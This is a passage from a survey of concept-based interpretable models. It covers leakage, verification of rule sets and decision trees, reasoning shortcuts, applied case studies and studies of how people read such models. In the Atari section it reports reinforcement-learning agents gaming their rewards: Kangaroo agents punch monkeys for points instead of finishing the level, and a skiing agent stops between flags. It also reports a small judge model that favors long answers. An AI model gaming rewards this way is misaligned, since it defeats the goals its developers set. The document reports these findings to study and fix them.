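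With the third list, the model became much less accurate when its concept estimates were replaced with true values. Rounding the estimates to yes or no had a similar effect, so Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the model relied on leakage in the exact probabilities. A rule learner that used only yes-or-no concepts could not use that leakage, but it would still learn its rules from the AI model's labeling mistakes.

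In the other benchmark, models check whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid if all 27 are true. The rule is a single long conjunction, so one mispredicted concept can make it false. When Skirzyński and colleagues lowered the image resolution, the encoder's accuracy on each concept fell by only a few points, but the share of boards with a mispredicted concept rose from a quarter to more than half. The share of boards that the standard model could label while staying 99% accurate fell from 80% to 59%.

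The Sudoku results also show an advantage of exact rules. When a model's prediction for a board was uncertain, the researchers gave the model the true values of all 27 concepts. For three of the four models, 38% to 49% of these predictions remained uncertain, mainly those for invalid boards with only a few violations. The rule "valid if all 27 hold" would have given a definite answer for every board.

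Skirzyński and colleagues warn that their benchmarks simplify real tasks, so models may score higher on them than on real data. The benchmarks are more useful for finding out why a model fails.

### Checking a rulebook against a requirement

When nobody knows the correct rules, people can still check whether the learned ones have a certain property. Formal verification does this in three steps:

1. Write the whole task predictor as one logical formula.
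2. Write the requirement as another formula.
3. Search for concept values that satisfy the first formula and violate the second.

If there are none, the requirement holds for every input the task predictor could receive, including combinations that did not appear in training or testing.

Suppose a rulebook for "apple" contains two rules, "round" and "round and not blue", and a neural selector chooses between them. The formula says that the selector chooses exactly one rule, and that

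apple ⇔ (rule 1 chosen and round) or (rule 2 chosen and round and not blue)

With two concepts and two rules, there are eight cases to check:

| Round | Blue | Output if rule 1 is chosen | Output if rule 2 is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | not apple | not apple |
| no | yes | not apple | not apple |
| yes | no | apple | apple |
| yes | yes | apple | not apple |

The requirement "only round things are apples" holds in all eight cases. "Nothing blue is an apple" fails in one case, where the object is round and blue and the selector picks rule 1. Adding "not blue" to rule 1 fixes the problem.

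The formula allows the selector to choose any rule, because the selector is a neural network whose behavior is hard to write as logic. A requirement that passes therefore holds whichever rule the selector chooses, but a failure may be a false alarm, since the selector might never choose rule 1 for a blue object.

Debot and colleagues verified two requirements by using a program to try every combination of concept values. On CelebA, they checked that a model with 12 concepts never predicts "wavy hair" for a bald person. This took at most 4,096 combinations, and the requirement holds because every wavy-hair rule that can be true includes "not bald". For digit addition, they checked that the model never accepts two digits for the same image. The model meets this requirement because its rules are long. The shorter rule "left digit 3 and right digit 4" would fail because it would still hold if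 the left image also counted as a 5.

Trying every combination of 112 concepts is impractical, but standard verification tools can often answer such questions without doing so. Both requirements are simple facts that anyone would expect to hold, and Debot and colleagues leave safety-critical applications to future work.

These checks assume hard concepts, but some of the guarantees also apply to soft ones. In the rulebook model, the probability of a label is a weighted average of the rules' truth values. If that probability is above 0.5, at least one rule has a truth value above 0.5. A rule's truth value is the product of its literals' values, none of which is greater than 1, so each literal must also be above 0.5, and the rule would hold with hard concepts too. A requirement that forbids a label under certain conditions therefore still holds with soft concepts, but one that demands a label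 may not. If "red" and "round" both have a probability of 0.7, the rule "red and round" has a truth value of 0.49, so the model rejects the apple even though both concepts count as present.

A requirement can also be wrong. In the robot benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues prevented the "has knees" concept from having a negative weight. A developer might reasonably impose this, since both types of robot can have knees and the encoder detects them no better than chance. But in the correct rule, the weight is negative. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, which would probably not alarm anyone, and accuracy on new robots rose. The harm appeared only when all the concepts were corrected, which improved the unrestricted model by about 8 points and the restricted one by only 1 or 2.

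### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

Trees are easier to verify than rulebooks because they have no selector and every input reaches exactly one leaf. To check that a tree never predicts "apple" when "blue" is present, a program lists the leaves labeled "apple" and looks for "not blue" on the path to each one. If a path lacks that condition, it shows which blue objects the tree would label "apple".

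In the fruit tree from earlier, the requirement "nothing yellow is an apple" holds, because the only path to "apple" is "not spotted and not yellow". The requirement "only yellow fruits are bananas" fails, because the tree classifies every spotted fruit as a banana without testing for yellow. A brown, spotted fruit is a counterexample.

A full eight-level tree is too long for most people to read, but a program can easily check it. Such checks make a large tree useful to someone who can't read all of it but knows which mistakes to rule out.

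A program should first remove any path that contradicts itself, for example by requiring a probability to be both above 0.7 and below 0.5. No input can reach the leaf at the end of such a path, so a violation there would be a false alarm. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) found contradictory paths in published trees and noted that these paths are easy to remove.

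### Conditions that a path doesn't need

A path can include conditions that its label doesn't need, like "not spotted" in the fruit tree's rule for yellow bananas. Izza and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read a message:

- long → skips
- short and new thread → reads
- short and follow-up and known author → reads
- short and follow-up and unknown author → skips

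The tree's path for a short follow-up from a known author has three conditions, but "short and known author" is enough to predict that the person will read it. The person would still read the message if it started a new thread. The tree tests the thread only to determine whether the author matters.

To find a minimal reason, a program goes through the conditions on the path and tries to drop each one. It keeps a condition only if dropping it would make a leaf with a different label reachable:

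1. Without "short", the message could be long, which leads to "skips". The program keeps the condition.
2. Without "follow-up", the remaining conditions are "short" and "known author". Both "skips" leaves are still out of reach, so the program drops the condition.
3. Without "known author", a short follow-up from an unknown author would lead to "skips". The program keeps the condition.

The time this takes grows only with the size of the tree times the number of features. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) had already described a fast method of this kind, and Izza and colleagues found the time needed in practice negligible.

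Searching for the best possible tree doesn't prevent redundant conditions. Izza and colleagues examined a tree for tic-tac-toe boards produced by the exact search program OSDT. They found a path with five conditions where two were enough to determine the prediction (an X in the bottom right corner and an X in the top right). They also prove that for some functions, even the smallest possible tree must have paths that are arbitrarily longer than the minimal reasons they contain. They conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. This is too harsh, since their own algorithm shortens the paths almost instantly, but software should show people the minimal reason and not just the path.

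A minimal reason also shows which of the encoder's estimates matter. In the message example, the prediction would be the same if the encoder had mistaken a new thread for a follow-up. If the encoder is 95% accurate on each concept and its errors are independent, it gets all eight conditions on a path right in 66% of cases. If three conditions are enough for the prediction, it gets those right in 86% of cases, and a person checking the prediction needs to look at only three concepts.

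A reason is "minimal" if no condition can be dropped from it, but it may not be the shortest reason or the only one. For example, the path for a long follow-up from an unknown author has the single condition "long". "Follow-up and unknown author" is also a sufficient reason for "skips", although neither condition is on the path. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) describes an image for which a single tree's decision has 19,115,685 minimal reasons, with only six conditions common to all of them. Finding the shortest reason is NP-hard, though the paper notes that programs can often find it in practice.

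Reasons that guarantee the label with high probability, rather than always, may be shorter, but they are harder to find. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast method can in general find even a minimal reason of this kind, let alone the shortest one.

### Correct labels from the wrong concepts

Verification checks how a model maps concept values to labels, but not whether those values correctly describe the world. A driving model may provably stop whenever the concept "pedestrian" is active and still run someone over because its encoder doesn't detect pedestrians.

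A model can apply correct rules and predict every label correctly while still getting the concepts wrong. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews such cases, which researchers call reasoning shortcuts. Suppose the rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and the model learns from images labeled only "stop" or "go". An encoder that outputs "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights produces the right label every time. More data doesn't help, because swapping the two concepts never changes the label.

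The error becomes dangerous when the rules change. If developers reuse the encoder in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when pedestrians are in the road. The explanations are wrong even before the rules change, since they give a red light as the reason for stopping when the reason was a pedestrian.

Suppose a model for digit addition has only two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Even if all its rules of arithmetic are correct, it can misread every digit and still get both sums right. For example, its encoder could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

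This problem mainly affects models that learn concepts from the final labels alone, like the Deep Concept Reasoner in its digit addition test. Most models discussed so far are less exposed because they learn from labeled concepts. The theory that Marconato and colleagues review also assumes that the rules are fixed in advance. A model that learns both concepts and rules has even more freedom because it can swap two concepts in both the encoder and the rules, so the final labels alone can never determine which name belongs to which concept.

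### Counting and removing shortcuts

For fixed rules, developers can count the possible shortcuts before training. If the training data include every combination of concepts and the encoder can learn any mapping, it can map each combination to any combination with the same label without causing a label error. A label shared by M combinations therefore allows M^M mappings, and the total is the product of these counts across all labels.

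In the driving example, three of the four combinations of "pedestrian" and "red light" lead to "stop" and one leads to "go", which allows 3³ × 1¹ = 27 mappings. Only one is correct, so the other 26 are shortcuts. XOR has two combinations for each label, which allows 2² × 2² = 16 mappings, 15 of them shortcuts. For larger tasks, Marconato and colleagues describe a program, countrss, that writes the conditions as a logical formula and counts its solutions.

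Marconato and colleagues present a 2025 theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues showing that if there are no shortcuts of the kind counted above, any model that fits the labels perfectly, given unlimited data, must have learned the correct concepts. The theorem assumes that the true concepts can be recovered from the input and determine the label. It also assumes that a model can't assign a label higher probability by spreading probability across concept combinations that lead to different labels.

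Developers can reduce the count in four ways:

- **Ask for a more informative label.** If a driving model had to predict a different label for each combination of pedestrian and red light, there would be no shortcuts, because no two combinations would share a label.
- **Add more varied training examples.** In the digit example, adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. The first fixes the meaning of 5, which then fixes 4 and 3, and 3 fixes 2.
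- **Change the training objective.** If the model also has to reconstruct the image from its concepts, it can no longer give two different digits the same value. Swapping two digits would still be possible.
- **Restrict the encoder.** If the same network has to read each bit in the XOR task separately, only one of the 15 shortcuts remains, which is to swap 0 and 1 everywhere. If the label is the sum of the bits instead of their XOR, none remain.

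In 2023, Wang and colleagues turned the last approach into a general condition for cases where one network reads each of k parts of the input separately. An input made of k copies of one concept must get a different label from an input made of k copies of any other concept. Sums meet this condition, since 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 differ, but XOR doesn't, since 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0. When the condition holds, the concept error shrinks along with the label error, but more slowly, and is at most on the order of the label error to the power 1/k. With two digits, a label error of 1% allows a concept error on the order of 10%.

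The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. A few images labeled "pedestrian, no red light" would rule out the swap in the driving example. But labels are expensive, and Marconato and colleagues consider it an open problem to find an effective remedy that needs few of them.

Developers can also find out which concepts are in doubt by training several models that learn different shortcuts and averaging their concept estimates. For a scene with a pedestrian, the models would all predict "stop", but some would detect a pedestrian and others a red light. Developers would then know to label those two concepts.

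## Case studies in robotics, games and medicine

Verification can find only the faults that someone has thought to describe. A person who reads a tree or a set of rules may also notice something nobody expected, and there are a few examples of this in applied work.

### A robot that picks its next step with a tree

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a decision tree to choose which of a robot arm's already trained skills to run next, such as opening a microwave or moving bread to a plate. The tree's concepts describe the camera image, for example "bread inside microwave" or "fridge door open". A language model proposed the concepts, people removed the ambiguous and redundant ones, and a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) labeled the training images. The tree received the encoder's concept probabilities for the current and previous steps, and could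 test at most seven of these probabilities on a path.

Wen and colleagues compared the tree with a sparse linear predictor, which used the same concepts and was trained to rely on few weights. Their black box was a vision-language model that read a task description and chose skills directly from the images. The completion rate is the share of a task's steps that a model gets right before its first mistake.

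| Task | Concepts available | Splits in the tree | Tests per decision | Completion: tree | Completion: sparse linear | Completion: black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 17 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 94.9 | 100.0 | 43.1 |
| Heating bread | 11 | 12.6 | 3.8 | 84.6 | 79.7 | 68.0 |
| Preparing iced cola | 14 | 17.6 | 4.1 | 95.1 | 87.3 | 19.6 |
| Brewing coffee | 21 | 55.4 | 5.8 | 37.1 | 18.2 | 5.5 |

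The figures are averages over five runs. The tree for the fruit task has eight splits, and so nine leaves, for nine skills, so it could hardly be smaller. The coffee tree has about 56 leaves for eight skills, but it still made its first mistake after about four of the 11 steps, on average. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

Although the linear predictor is called "sparse", it had 16 to 19 nonzero weights per skill, so a person checking a single score has to add up that many terms. On the bread task, it used an average of 19 of its 22 inputs (11 concepts at two points in time) per skill. But on the fruit task, where it beat the tree, it kept its completion rate with only its seven most important concepts.

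These results don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a tree, because neither of the models it was compared with is a neural predictor over the same concepts. The black box worked from a task description, while the tree learned from five demonstrations of each task. The tests were also small, with ten episodes for each task except coffee, which had five. Each task has one correct order of steps, so a fixed script with no camera input would have completed every episode. The completion rate therefore measures how well a model recognizes the current stage of a task from images, rather than how well it plans. The researchers also ran the correct skill whenever the model chose a wrong one, so the robot never had to recover from a mistake.

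The tree's main advantage is in tracing mistakes. When it picks the wrong skill, the procedure of Wen and colleagues has three steps:

1. Among the leaves that hold the correct skill, find the one whose path shares the most tests with the path the tree took.
2. Look at the last test that the two paths share. Its concept sent the decision the wrong way.
3. Compare that concept with the image, correct it if it is wrong, and run the tree again.

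In one case, the bread was already in the microwave, but the tree selected the skill for opening the door instead of the one for closing it. The procedure flagged the concept "bread inside microwave", which had a value of 0.555. Setting that value to 1 made the tree select the correct skill.

The tree rejected the score of 0.555 only because it had learned a threshold of 0.578. Under the usual threshold of 0.5, the concept would have counted as "present". Wen and colleagues treat this as an encoder error, but the threshold contributed just as much to the mistake, and correcting the concept for one image doesn't change the threshold for the next. The procedure also requires someone to know the correct skill already, so it can explain mistakes but not detect them.

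The results also show signs of leakage. Wen and colleagues varied the weight of the term in the encoder's training objective that rewards predicting the skill. On the coffee task, raising the weight from 0 to 1 increased the completion rate from 44% to 80%, with the best tree depth for each setting. On the cola task, a small weight helped slightly, but a weight of 0.5 lowered the rate from 90% to 74%. They suggest that strong pressure to predict the skill can distort the concepts. The large gain on coffee could therefore mean that the concept values had come to encode the stage of the task, so that a path through the tree would reflect more than the cups and kettles it names.

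### A Pong agent that watched the wrong object

In a study of video games, a decision tree revealed a fault in an agent's whole strategy, rather than in single decisions as with the robot. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents built for nine Atari games. The agents' concepts are measurements, such as an object's position or the vertical distance between two objects. A program reads the objects from the game's memory, and fixed formulas compute the relations between them. A small neural network learns to play from these values by trial and error, and an algorithm called VIPER then converts the network into a decision tree.

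In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The agent's tree based its move on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues traced this surprising strategy to how the opponent moves. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a short delay, so their heights have a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

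The score did not reveal a problem. The agent won by an average of 17.2 points, compared with 16.4 for a deep network that played from the screen images and 14.6 for a human player. But when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the agent did no better than one that moved at random.

The deep networks' performance collapsed in the same test. Researchers often explain such networks with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence the output. Here the maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the networks were playing sensibly. Only the tree gave the researchers a reason to run the test. The result is weaker evidence about the networks than about the tree, because hiding a paddle also produces images unlike any the networks had trained on.

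Delfosse and colleagues fixed the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects. The new agent scored 17.5 in the normal game and could also play against the invisible opponent. Removing an object from the input of a network that reads pixels would have been much harder.

Their second example depends less on the tree. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but agents stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys because this earned more points. Anyone watching the game could have seen this. To fix it, the researchers used the concepts to define an extra reward for moving toward the young kangaroo, and the agent then completed the level. Such rewards can also go wrong. In a skiing game, an agent rewarded for being close to both flags of a gate stopped between them, so the researchers added a reward for speed.

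Delfosse and colleagues report that their agents at least matched the deep networks on all nine games and beat them on five. The comparison favors the trees in some games. In Kangaroo, the tree that got an extra reward scored 4,050, while the deep network, which didn't get one, scored 790. The same type of network scored 13,297 under the settings of an older version of the games. In Boxing, the tree beat the network only with the full list of concepts (97.1 to 90.3), and scored 69.0 with the shortened list.

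The trees also depended more than the neural versions on having the right concepts. Without the relations, the trees did worse on six games, while the neural versions did noticeably worse on only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions, which a tree can only approximate in steps. The paper explains decisions by showing the path for a particular moment in a game, and lists shallower trees among its plans for future work. One surprising test in the Pong path was enough to make a reader suspicious, but a fault deep in a large tree might affect few of the moments that anyone looks at.

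### Rules for skin lesions and blood cells

In medicine, readers can compare learned rules with textbooks. In *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Concept Rule Learner to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant from 48 findings, such as "ulcer" and "crust", and to sort white blood cells into five types from 24 visible attributes. The model converts each concept to yes or no, passes the results through layers of "and" and "or" units, and adds up the weights of the rules that hold. It has two layers of 256 units, so it can contain hundreds of rules.

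The rules that Gao and colleagues present agree with medical knowledge. Ulcers, crusts and visible small blood vessels count toward malignancy, and a round nucleus that fills most of the cell indicates a lymphocyte. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because a doctor who looks for familiar rules in a long list will probably find some even if other rules are faulty. Gao and colleagues do not report any faulty rules.

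On skin lesions, Gao and colleagues' model was 76.0% accurate, compared with 76.4% for a standard concept bottleneck model, a difference far smaller than the variation between test splits. On a second set of skin images that it had not trained on, it was 73.5% accurate, compared with 64.3% for the next best concept model. Its lead was smaller in F1 score, which penalizes a model more for favoring the more common label, at 63.4 to 59.7. Gao and colleagues compared their model only with other concept models, not with a black box.

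Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included a black box in *NeRD*. They tested LogicCBM, which adds up small formulas over pairs of concepts, on two skin datasets. Derm7pt has 28 concept values in seven groups, and the task is to recognize melanoma. Their version of Fitzpatrick17k has 32 concepts, and the task is to separate benign from malignant lesions.

| Model | Derm7pt: diagnosis | Derm7pt: concepts | Fitzpatrick17k: diagnosis | Fitzpatrick17k: concepts |
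|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 81.8 | – | 88.0 | – |
| Concept bottleneck model, joint | 79.5 | 75.0 | 88.4 | 79.7 |
| Concept bottleneck model, sequential | 79.0 | 78.8 | 76.9 | 91.6 |
| LogicCBM, joint | 79.8 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 69.0 |
| LogicCBM, sequential | 78.0 | 64.8 | 88.5 | 71.8 |

Logic rules barely reduced accuracy when only the diagnoses were scored. The jointly trained LogicCBM correctly diagnosed eight fewer of the 395 Derm7pt test cases than the black box, and the two were about equally accurate on Fitzpatrick17k.

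LogicCBM's concept accuracy on both Derm7pt and Fitzpatrick17k is well below what a model would score by marking every concept as absent. In Derm7pt, seven of the 28 values are present in each case, so such a model would be right 75% of the time if all values count equally. In Fitzpatrick17k, about three of 32 concepts are present, so it would score about 91%. LogicCBM's rules may refer to an "atypical pigment network", but the values they use are a poor guide to whether a dermatologist would see one, and a doctor who read only the rules and the accuracy of the diagnoses would not find this out.

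The low concept scores may come from how Yang and colleagues trained the model rather than from the logic layer. With sequential training, the choice of predictor can't affect the encoder, so the two sequential models should detect concepts about equally well, but their concept scores on Derm7pt differ by 14 points.

Yang and colleagues also counted how often correcting concepts repairs a diagnosis, which the robot study did not. They took the 82 Derm7pt cases in which the sequential concept bottleneck model got both the diagnosis and at least one concept wrong, and corrected all the wrong concepts, an average of 6.6 per case. This fixed 16 diagnoses, raising accuracy by 4.05 percentage points, but left the other 66 wrong. That model has no tree or rules, but the result suggests that the few examples in which a single correction solved the problem may not be typical.

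Their own system, NeRD, uses LogicCBM's rules to write short explanations and trains a vision-language model to produce similar ones. It reached 80.8% on Derm7pt and 88.7% on Fitzpatrick17k. But the vision-language model makes the diagnosis, so nothing guarantees that the diagnosis was based on the explanation.

### Trees over the scores of reward models

Developers train language models partly with reward models, which score how good an answer is. Li (2025) used small decision trees to study what such scores depend on. The data are pairs of answers that people rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each judge, human or AI, Li fitted a tree that uses the differences between the two answers' ratings to predict which answer the judge prefers. The trees have at most three levels and eight leaves, so they are small enough to read in full.

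The trees for human judges and for OpenAI's GPT-4o both test helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, starts with verbosity, and Li concludes that this model overvalues long answers. The finding is plausible and useful, but these trees only describe the judges. A three-level tree will miss some of a judge's choices, and its fidelity limits how much a reader can conclude from it. The human tree is also less informative than it looks, since "people prefer the more helpful answer" nearly restates what they were asked to decide.

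Li also built a reward model in which the tree determines the preferred answer. An existing model with 27 billion parameters was trained to predict the five ratings, and a three-level tree converted the differences between two answers' ratings into a preference. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it scored 95.4, compared with 94.3 for the original model. The gain can't be attributed to the tree alone, because the new model was also trained on additional human ratings. The tree's first test separates answers whose predicted helpfulness differs by as little as 0.03 on the five-point scale. No human rater could check a difference that small, so the most important step in the tree depends on the network's precise output.

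### How often reading finds a fault

In the Pong case, reading the tree exposed a serious fault that was not visible in the agent's high scores or importance maps. We can't tell from case studies how often this happens, because researchers have little reason to write about a tree they read without finding anything, and a fault that every reader missed can't appear in a case study.

Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, inspected linear predictors of 221 diagnoses from CT scans, all in the same way. For each diagnosis, they looked up the radiology report phrase that best matched what the predictor relied on. A single phrase about calcium in the aorta and coronary arteries came first for 20 diagnoses, including urinary tract infection and major depression. Calcium builds up with age, so these predictors may have been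 estimating the patient's age. For 86 diagnoses, Wu and colleagues then restricted the predictors to evidence that clinicians considered relevant. The average AUC was 75.1 with the restriction and 74.1 without it, so the dubious evidence had not been necessary.

An audit like this counts only the faults that readers find. To count the ones they miss, researchers must already know where the faults are. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) describes such a test, with flaws planted in neural networks that decide whether to plan a radiotherapy request or escalate it. A language model examined the networks' weights and missed some of the flaws. It also made four false claims, each saying that a network broke a rule that the researchers had not tampered with. The same design would work for concept trees. Researchers could change a threshold or swap the labels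 of two leaves, then record how many of these changes readers notice.

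## Experiments with people who use and read the models

A readable model might give people three abilities: following a rule from the concepts to the label, noticing faults in the model, and making better decisions with its help. Planting faults in a tree and counting how many readers notice them would test only the second. People who have one of these abilities may lack another. Anyone can apply the rule "yellow → banana" to a lemon and get "banana", but only someone who knows fruit will notice the mistake. A person who spots every fault may still decide no better if the faults are rare, or if finding them makes the person distrust the model when it is right.

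### Following a rule to its output

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how long people take to apply sets of rules. They recruited 900 people through an online marketplace for small tasks and kept 367, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions. The rules described what invented aliens like to eat or which medicines suit them, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check whether a given recommendation was consistent with the rules, or decide whether the answer would change if one observation changed.

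| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, food | Extra seconds, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each rule's output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more newly defined concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts had a clear effect in both domains. Length had statistically significant effects in only one domain, and repetition had no statistically significant effect in either. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), the conference version of the study, ranks the three kinds of complexity in that order.

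A "newly defined concept" here is a combination of observations that the rules use as a unit, as a driving model might define "danger in front" and then refer to it. Each one added as much reading time as five or six extra lines. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination than when they named it and defined it separately. Developers who shorten a rulebook by naming intermediate concepts may therefore slow its readers down.

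None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. That may be because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules slowed them down instead of causing mistakes. Accuracy did depend on the type of question. In the experiment on length, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high for "would the answer change?" as for "what do the rules recommend?". A user who wonders whether to correct a concept is asking whether the answer would change, though software can answer that by rerunning the model.

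For trees, the most detailed study is *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016). They asked data-mining experts, students and other computer specialists 98 questions about trees that classify animals. Of the 69 respondents, 52 answered every question. Respondents classified animals correctly 97.6% of the time. They were correct 87.7% of the time when asked which of an animal's properties would have to change to put it in a different class. Experts (96%) did much better than students (83%) on this second task.

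The depth of the leaf people had to reach slowed them down most. In the classification task, they took significantly longer to answer when the leaf was deeper in 13 of 18 comparisons. The number of leaves mattered less, and hardly at all if the answer was near the root. But when people rated how hard a whole tree was to understand, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves across 11 trees. So path length matters most for local readability and the number of leaves for global readability, at least in trees of this size. The largest had 11 leaves, while a full eight-level tree for CUB has 256.

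In the study by Piltaver and colleagues, respondents found a tree with meaningful names clearly easier to understand than the same tree with meaningless ones, which supports the use of named concepts. They also took longer and made more errors when checking a negated statement than a positive one, and negation had a larger effect than the tree's depth or number of leaves. The negations were in the questions, not in the trees, but the result suggests that people may struggle to check rules like the one for the Sooty Albatross, which requires 93 concepts to be absent.

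### Trees, lists, tables and formulas

Huysmans and colleagues compared three formats in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). Participants classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. The results favored decision tables, which list combinations of conditions so that each case matches exactly one entry. Piltaver and colleagues point out that all the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats, so the ranking may not hold for people with practice.

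Rules in a fixed order seem harder to read than unordered ones. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 66 students used five kinds of rule model, all fitted to the same credit-card data, to predict the outcome for new cases. They were least accurate with the model that joined its rules by "else if". The paper suggests that the order caused this, which is plausible because readers have to remember that the third rule in such a list applies only when the first two don't. But the five models also differed in size and content, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order.

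*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that people worked through five prompts faster with a tree or a rule list than with a small neural network, and rated the tree and the rule list more highly. Judging by its statistics, the study had only about 15 participants. Lage and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on models that predict house prices, in which people were worse at predicting the output of longer models and of black boxes. But Lage and colleagues also cite studies in which people found larger models easier to understand, and they can't tell whether the conflict comes from the models, the tasks or the definitions of "interpretable".

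People prefer different rule formats even when they can read all of them. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants read loan and fraud rules in four forms, and 92% to 100% of their answers about the effect of a given condition were correct. Finance and risk professionals chose a "directional" rule in 57% of cases and point scores in 29%, while AI researchers chose the directional rule in 18% and point scores in 72%. Both groups rarely chose the original formula, a product of features. A developer who tests a display on colleagues may therefore pick the wrong format for its intended users.

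### How many concepts people want to see

Long lists of concepts can burden users even before they read a rule. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which participants preferred to see no more than 32 concepts. They put their own 22 skin findings in a scrollable list so that users wouldn't see them all at once. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts, citing a concern from a 2023 paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues that people may find models with many concepts impractical.

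The figure of 32 concepts is a preference, not a measured limit on how many people can check correctly. It is far below the 112 concepts that most researchers use for CUB. A tree has an advantage because each prediction uses only the concepts on one path, while a weighted sum or a 112-literal rule uses the whole list. A path of eight tests is well within the preferred number.

### Noticing a faulty rule

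People's ability to apply a rule is weak evidence that they can criticize it. Lage and colleagues chose aliens as their subject so that participants could not use prior knowledge, which also means that nobody could have noticed a wrong rule.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports experiments in which people saw pairs of rules and judged which was more plausible. They did not find longer rules less plausible on any of the datasets, and on two of them they strongly preferred the longer rule. So the rules people read fastest are not always the ones they find most believable. An added condition can make a rule more reliable, but it can also be redundant, like "not spotted" in the fruit tree's rule for yellow bananas. People who find detail convincing are unlikely to look for redundant conditions.

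In one of Piltaver and colleagues' tasks, respondents had to find an unusual property in a tree, such as that some birds don't fly. They were correct 72.8% of the time, the lowest share of any task, with experts at 89% and students at 64%. These respondents knew the subject, knew there was something to find, and had a tree with at most 11 leaves. Someone inspecting a larger tree without being told that it contains a surprise would presumably do worse. The unusual properties were also true, so the task didn't test whether people can find errors.

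### Deciding with a concept model's help

Bogani and colleagues ran two studies with 705 participants after exclusions. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person judged ten items without feedback, and the model was right on eight of them. The researchers assigned people, mostly at random, to one of four conditions: no support, the model's label only, the label with six concepts marked as detected or not, and the same display with concepts that people could switch on or off to see whether the label changed.

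The two tasks were chosen to differ in how familiar they are and how clear their concepts are. Most people are used to judging emails, but concepts such as "operational tone" are open to interpretation. The sparrows are unfamiliar to most people, though anyone can look for a striped chest or a white throat. The researchers removed the senders' addresses from the emails because a suspicious address reveals fraud and none of the six concepts covers addresses.

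| Participants' accuracy | No support | Label only | Concepts shown | Concepts adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Birds | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |

Anyone who always copied the model's label would have scored 80%. On emails, people scored significantly higher with each of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three did not differ significantly from one another. On birds, only the two displays with concepts significantly improved scores over no support, and neither was significantly better than the label alone.

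The studies had about 85 people per condition and ten judgments each, so they would usually fail to detect a true advantage of three points. The results are compatible with either a modest benefit from showing concepts or no benefit.

The averages do not show how results differed between items the model got right and items it got wrong. For emails that the model misclassified, people who saw only its label were right 55% of the time, and people who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time. This is the clearest sign in either study that concepts help people resist a wrong answer. On birds, support helped significantly only when the model was right. The reported averages imply that unaided people were right roughly 69% of the time on the two birds that were difficult for the model, and people who could adjust the concepts were right 60% of the time. That difference was not significant,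 but it suggests that some people accepted wrong answers from the model that they would have avoided alone.

The bird study excluded 209 of 551 participants, most of them for failing attention checks. Two thirds of those who failed were in the group without support. If the people who remained in that group were unusually attentive, the study would understate the benefit of support. After the first 400 participants, the researchers stopped assigning conditions at random and filled the groups that were short of people, but leaving out these later recruits did not change the results.

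### Who corrected the concepts

The adjustable display also shows how well people notice wrong concept values.

| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept values that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Correct concept values that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| People who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |
| Accuracy on items where the person changed a concept | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on other items | 83% | 79% |

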